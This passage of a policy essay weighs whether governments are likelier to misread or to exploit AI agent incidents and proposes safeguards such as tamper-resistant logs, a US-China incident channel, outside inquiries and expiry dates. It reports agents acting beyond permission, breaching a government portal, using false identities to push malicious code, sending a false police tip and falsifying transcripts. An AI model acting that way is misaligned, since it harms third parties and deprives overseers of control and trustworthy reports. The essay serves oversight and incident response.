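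Beijing could offer something better by letting investigators from Singapore interview her. It also missed an easy chance to help its case. When the Bloomberg reporter described the CNN story, which supported the Chinese position, Mao replied only that China had made its position clear. She may have had no new instructions, or Beijing may have wanted less attention on the subject just before a summit.

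The people who played the suspicion down also had interests. Trump had bought Nvidia shares, and the company had given $25 million towards his White House ballroom. Jensen Huang wanted to keep his job. In 2025 he told CNN that in the end he didn't think it mattered which country got there first in AI, but he wrote to the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition". He also said that American companies should have first access to the best chips, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against a bill to guarantee that. He may have changed his mind, but he expressed these views when he needed senators to trust him, so they deserve the same suspicion as a hawk's views would in that position.

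### Incidents that changed little

Scott approved the three bills only five weeks after the first report about Alice Huang. The Hugging Face intrusion was a far more direct sign of danger from AI, but more than four months after it became public, it had led to a voluntary accord and some unfinished proposals. Lau and colleagues mention a new group of House members who plan to assess AI failures quickly, a redrafted bill that would expand incident reporting, and a business group's request for power to halt the release of dangerous models. The agents' uploads to RubyGems do not seem to have helped anyone's campaign during the four months when their author was unknown.

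The difference has little to do with how serious or well proven the incidents were. The chip bills already had texts, sponsors and committee votes, and a scandal left their main opponent unable to resist just after an election. Supporters of a slowdown had only an essay and an open letter. When a large policy follows a doubtful incident within weeks, observers should therefore suspect a lie only after checking how much of the policy was prepared in advance. The speed of the response was suspicious at Mukden, but Congress can easily pass a bill within weeks if it has been discussing it all year.

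## Which response is likelier after an AI incident, and what each calls for

After most AI incidents, leaders are more likely to use the event to justify a policy they already wanted than to misread it and start a dangerous quarrel. But a misreading during a military crisis could do much more damage. This forecast rests more on judgement than data, because there is no known case of a government punishing a rival for something an AI agent did on its own.

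### Why leaders might misread an AI incident

Leaders may have to respond quickly. The political scientist Barry Posen called it "inadvertent escalation" when a conflict gets worse without either side intending it, for example because an ordinary air raid happens to threaten the enemy's nuclear weapons. In *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022), James Johnson argues that AI could raise this risk by speeding up military decisions and filling a crisis with misleading information. He has also revived an old worry about "catalytic" war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. An AI agent that broke its limits could provoke such a war without anyone planning it.

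However, a fast attack doesn't always need a fast response. Participants at a workshop run by NIST, the American standards agency, warned that AI agents' failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That is a serious problem for engineers trying to disconnect a system, but a president who hears about a four-minute intrusion can usually wait until the next day to respond, unless the intruder seems to be disabling the country's nuclear forces or their communications.

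Private companies hold much of the evidence, and they have often been slow to produce it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026 that agents had acted without permission in training or tests. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach of its Medicare portal. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Mitiga sells security services, so its executive has reason to stress the delays, but he credits the 72-day figure to Anthropic itself. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing would have had nearly three months to blame Washington before OpenAI reported the breach.

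An agent that breaks its limits can also behave much like a human spy. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a hacking exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions outside it, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary products would do this. But an investigator would normally take false identities as a sign that a person had something to hide. If agents also use false identities when trying to finish a task, finding them does little to help investigators tell a control incident from espionage.

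The officials judging an incident may rely on AI tools themselves, and those tools may all make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. If three systems agreed, officials could therefore think they had three expert opinions when they had something closer to one. McNamara had a similar problem in 1964, when several of his reasons for believing in the attack came from a single bad translation.

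AI advisers might also lean towards confrontation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had leading models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and none ever chose to give way. This is only weak evidence of what an AI adviser would recommend, because the models were playing leaders in a game rather than advising real ones.

### The record of restraint

States have mostly answered cyberattacks with restraint, which is the main reason to doubt that a misread AI incident would lead to war. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which attacks had the same effects but used different means. They found less public support for retaliating with force when the attack was a cyberattack.

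Governments have behaved similarly. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. The United States and Britain waited until February 2018 to publicly blame the Russian military, and responded with condemnation and sanctions. Officials who aren't sure who attacked them have a defensible reason to wait, and they are unsure more often after computer attacks than after missile strikes.

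This record may make AI incidents look safer than they are, because the attackers also showed restraint. An intelligence service generally avoids disrupting computers whose failure could start a war, but an agent trying to pass a test may have no information about which computers those are. Kreps and Schneider's results may also not apply to leaders, because they surveyed members of the public, who were not making decisions during a military crisis.

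Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war are still lacking. He was calling for more work, and he expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly. But his point is also a fair criticism of the literature on escalation, which is better at explaining why leaders might be confused than at showing why they would then attack.

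### How well AI fits the conditions for a pretext

Leaders already have policies that an AI incident could help justify. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules four days earlier. A new intrusion by a Chinese model would help to justify that policy whether or not Beijing had ordered it. But most of the policies that people now connect with AI incidents are export rules, laws and budgets, and there is little sign that anyone in power wants a war over AI.

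Whether leaders need consent depends on the policy. The Commerce Department didn't need an incident to issue its November rule, because it could do so without a vote in Congress. New laws and large budgets do need Congress, and a law to restrain AI companies would also have to get past the president. Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Supporters of such a law therefore have the most to gain from a frightening incident.

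The ambiguity often lasts. The RubyGems case took four months to solve. Investigators may also be unable to recreate an incident, because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this difficulty among the problems raised at the NIST workshop.

Quick exposure is a greater risk after a civilian incident than after a military one. The developer, the victim and the companies that host their computers may each have records of what a civilian agent did, and outside researchers may be able to study the traces it left. But armed forces and intelligence agencies can keep their records secret for decades, as the NSA did after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

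### Comparing the two paths with numbers

A misreading does harm only if somebody blames a foreign state that did not order the act, leaders believe the accusation, and they do something damaging before a correction arrives. A pretext requires only one actor with a prior policy, the power to pursue it and little concern for the truth.

Suppose there are 1,000 serious control incidents, most of them at private companies. The figures here are invented to show how the comparison works. In calm times, officials blame a foreign state in 200 of the incidents, and leaders believe them in 100. In 10 of those, or 1 per cent of all incidents, leaders do damage before they learn that the officials were wrong.

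In a crisis the steps are linked, because the fear that makes officials blame a rival also makes leaders believe those officials and act early. If the three figures rise to 60, 80 and 40 per cent, about 19 per cent of incidents end in a harmful misreading. At that rate, if 50 of the 1,000 incidents happen during a crisis, they produce about 10 harmful misreadings, as many as the other 950 combined.

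To estimate the number of pretexts, suppose that half of the 1,000 incidents would help some powerful person's existing policy, and that 40 per cent of those people use the incident. If a quarter of those who use it don't believe what they say or don't care whether it is true, there are 50 pretexts and 150 sincere uses.

To compare the harm, we can count an unjust sanction or a wasteful law as 1 point and an armed clash between nuclear powers as 1,000. Suppose a clash results from one in 20 misreadings made during a crisis, no misreadings made in calm times, and one in 500 pretexts.

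| | Harmful misreadings | Pretexts |
|---|---|---|
| Number per 1,000 incidents | 19 | 50 |
| Ordinary harm, in points | 19 | 50 |
| Expected armed clashes | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Harm from clashes, in points | 480 | 100 |
| Total harm, in points | 499 | 150 |

Pretexts are more than twice as common in this example, but misreadings do over three times as much harm in total. Small changes in the assumptions can erase or reverse this difference. If only 10 of the 1,000 incidents happened during a crisis, misreadings would do about 108 points of harm, less than pretexts. If one pretext in 110 led to a clash, the two would do about equal harm.

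The figure for pretexts that lead to a clash is low because people mostly use AI incidents to argue for rules and funding. It is open to doubt, since the plotters at Mukden and the Soviet leaders in 1939 both used pretexts to start wars. The figure should be far higher for a government that wanted to seize territory.

### Four kinds of incident

These averages hide large differences between kinds of incident. In the table, a bad response is a damaging step leaders take because of a misreading (motivated or not) or a policy they defend with a pretext. The percentages are rough judgements.

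| Incident | Bad responses that are misreadings | Bad responses that are pretexts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent inside a rival's government network | 70% | 30% | Retaliation before the company recognises its own agent |
| An infrastructure failure during a crisis | 60% | 40% | Military action before engineers find the cause |
| A malfunction in a military system | 65% | 35% | Return fire, followed by secrecy |
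| An accident at a domestic laboratory | 15% | 85% | A lasting law that doesn't address the cause |

An American company's AI agent inside a Chinese ministry's network would look like espionage, because governments spy on each other's ministries. China could reasonably blame Washington at first, and the true explanation, that the company had lost control of a test, would sound like an excuse. But governments usually tolerate espionage, so most such misreadings would probably end in a protest or a retaliatory hack, unless the agent was in a network that controls weapons, especially nuclear ones. Australia's experience is a poor guide to this case because Australia is an American ally and had less reason to suspect spying.

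An infrastructure failure during a crisis would be frightening, but engineers could often find the cause quickly, as they did after the American ground stop in November. Leaders would therefore usually misread it only briefly, although even a day could be too long if two navies were already facing each other. Once engineers had found the cause, pretext would become the greater risk, since a blackout helps anyone who wants a bigger budget or emergency powers.

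If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, everyone might know whose drone it was but not whether anyone had ordered it to fire. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Such an agreement could give both sides rules for behaviour and a habit of discussing incidents, though it would not prove that any particular incident was an accident.

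Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, have agreed on something much vaguer. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that both sides thought no major military operation should start without a human involved. The two governments did not put this in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise might even make an accident harder to believe, because if a government has said that people make these decisions, its rival could reasonably conclude that a person had decided to fire. A pretext is also possible, since the armed forces would hold nearly all the evidence.

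An accident at a domestic laboratory gives leaders little reason to blame a rival, though staff might suspect sabotage at first. People would mostly argue about what to do next, and many already know what they want. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning on 22 November about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is very likely sincere, as most people who used a laboratory accident to argue for a policy probably would be. Pretexts would come from people who cared less about the cause, such as a company that wanted its competitors restricted.

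### Saving the evidence and saying how sure you are

Investigators should start by saving the records, because nobody can correct a misreading without them. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the American cyber defence agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because of a presidential order on terminology.

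The agencies recommend keeping time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also want companies to save the model itself, as far as an investigation needs it, and a record of the actions that safeguards blocked. Agents should have no access to the monitoring logs. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Cross-checking is sensible but less reliable than it sounds, because models from different companies often share errors.

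If an outsider took over an agent by feeding it false instructions, the agencies would not count the result as a control incident. But the victim might see the same intrusion as in a control incident, so the logs need to record what the agent read as well as what it did.

The agencies wrote the practices for laboratories, and the Mitiga executive complains that the practices neglect the victims. He is right that a victim's own logs are valuable, because the agent did not write them. This matters more now that investigators have caught OpenAI's agents falsifying some of their transcripts. Victims also need to keep their logs for a long time, since a ministry that deleted them after 60 days would have had no logs to check when OpenAI's notice arrived on day 84.

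Preserved logs mainly guard against misreading, but they also make a pretext riskier, because they may later show what officials could have known.

Officials should then state their confidence in each claim separately. They might be very confident that an AI agent carried out an intrusion, fairly confident about which company's model it used, and quite unsure whether any government ordered it. A single confidence level for "the attack" would hide these differences. Eurasia Review similarly suggests that incident records should separate what an agent did from what researchers think it intended.

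Stating confidence levels also guards mainly against misreading. It helps a little against pretext, because a leader who claims certainty contradicts what his own officials have already published. But officials need to give reasons too, which Anthropic largely failed to do when it blamed China for the 2025 espionage campaign.

### A direct line to Beijing

A direct channel would let a government tell its rival that an agent had escaped and nobody had ordered it to attack. On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for SI incidents. China confirmed this the next day in very similar words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Bessent said the wider dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI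 cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The channel does not seem to be working yet. In September, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Bessent's November speech also gave no start date or explanation of how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition".

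Each government would also have to learn of an incident before it could report it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The American practices are voluntary, but a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That would help, but 72 hours is a long time in a crisis, and companies still couldn't report escapes they hadn't noticed.

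Experts disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan's threshold would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out a quiet intrusion into a ministry, one of the incidents a rival is most likely to misread. Triolo's would cover that intrusion but lead to many more calls. The governments could start with Triolo's threshold for government and military networks and use Chan's for everything else.

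A rival might doubt the message, because a government that had ordered an attack would also want to call it an accident. The message would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, since a government running a successful spying operation would have no reason to reveal it. Sending logs would also help, though they might reveal secrets about the model. Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

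A channel guards against misreading but does very little to stop a leader who wants to use the incident as a pretext. He can ignore the call, although he would then have to worry about a record showing that his rival had warned him.

### Outside inquiries and expiry dates

An outside inquiry is better protection against a pretext, because it lets people who don't want the policy examine the reason given for it. It can also correct a motivated misreading that officials would rather not re-examine. Honest leaders can use an inquiry to wait without looking weak, as Britain did after Dogger Bank. Refusing one can be a sign of a pretext, as the Soviet refusal was after Mainila.

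The October practices advise companies to work with independent auditors, mainly to check their safeguards in advance. An auditor chosen by an American company would probably not persuade Beijing. Investigators from a neutral country might, but an American laboratory would be reluctant to show them how its best model works. An inquiry would also take weeks or months, so it could not prevent a mistake on the first day.

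Governments should therefore put expiry dates on emergency measures they take before the facts are known. This mainly guards against pretext, because a leader who used a doubtful incident to get new powers would have to ask for them again once people knew more. It also limits the damage from an honest mistake. The Gulf of Tonkin resolution, passed after a reported attack that never happened, had no fixed end date, and Congress did not repeal it until January 1971, more than six years later.

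An expiry date is not enough if renewal is automatic. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of those provisions permanent. A better rule would require officials to present the current evidence about the original incident before any vote to renew. Six months would be a reasonable limit for measures that follow an AI incident, because the slowest correction so far, in the RubyGems case, took four months.
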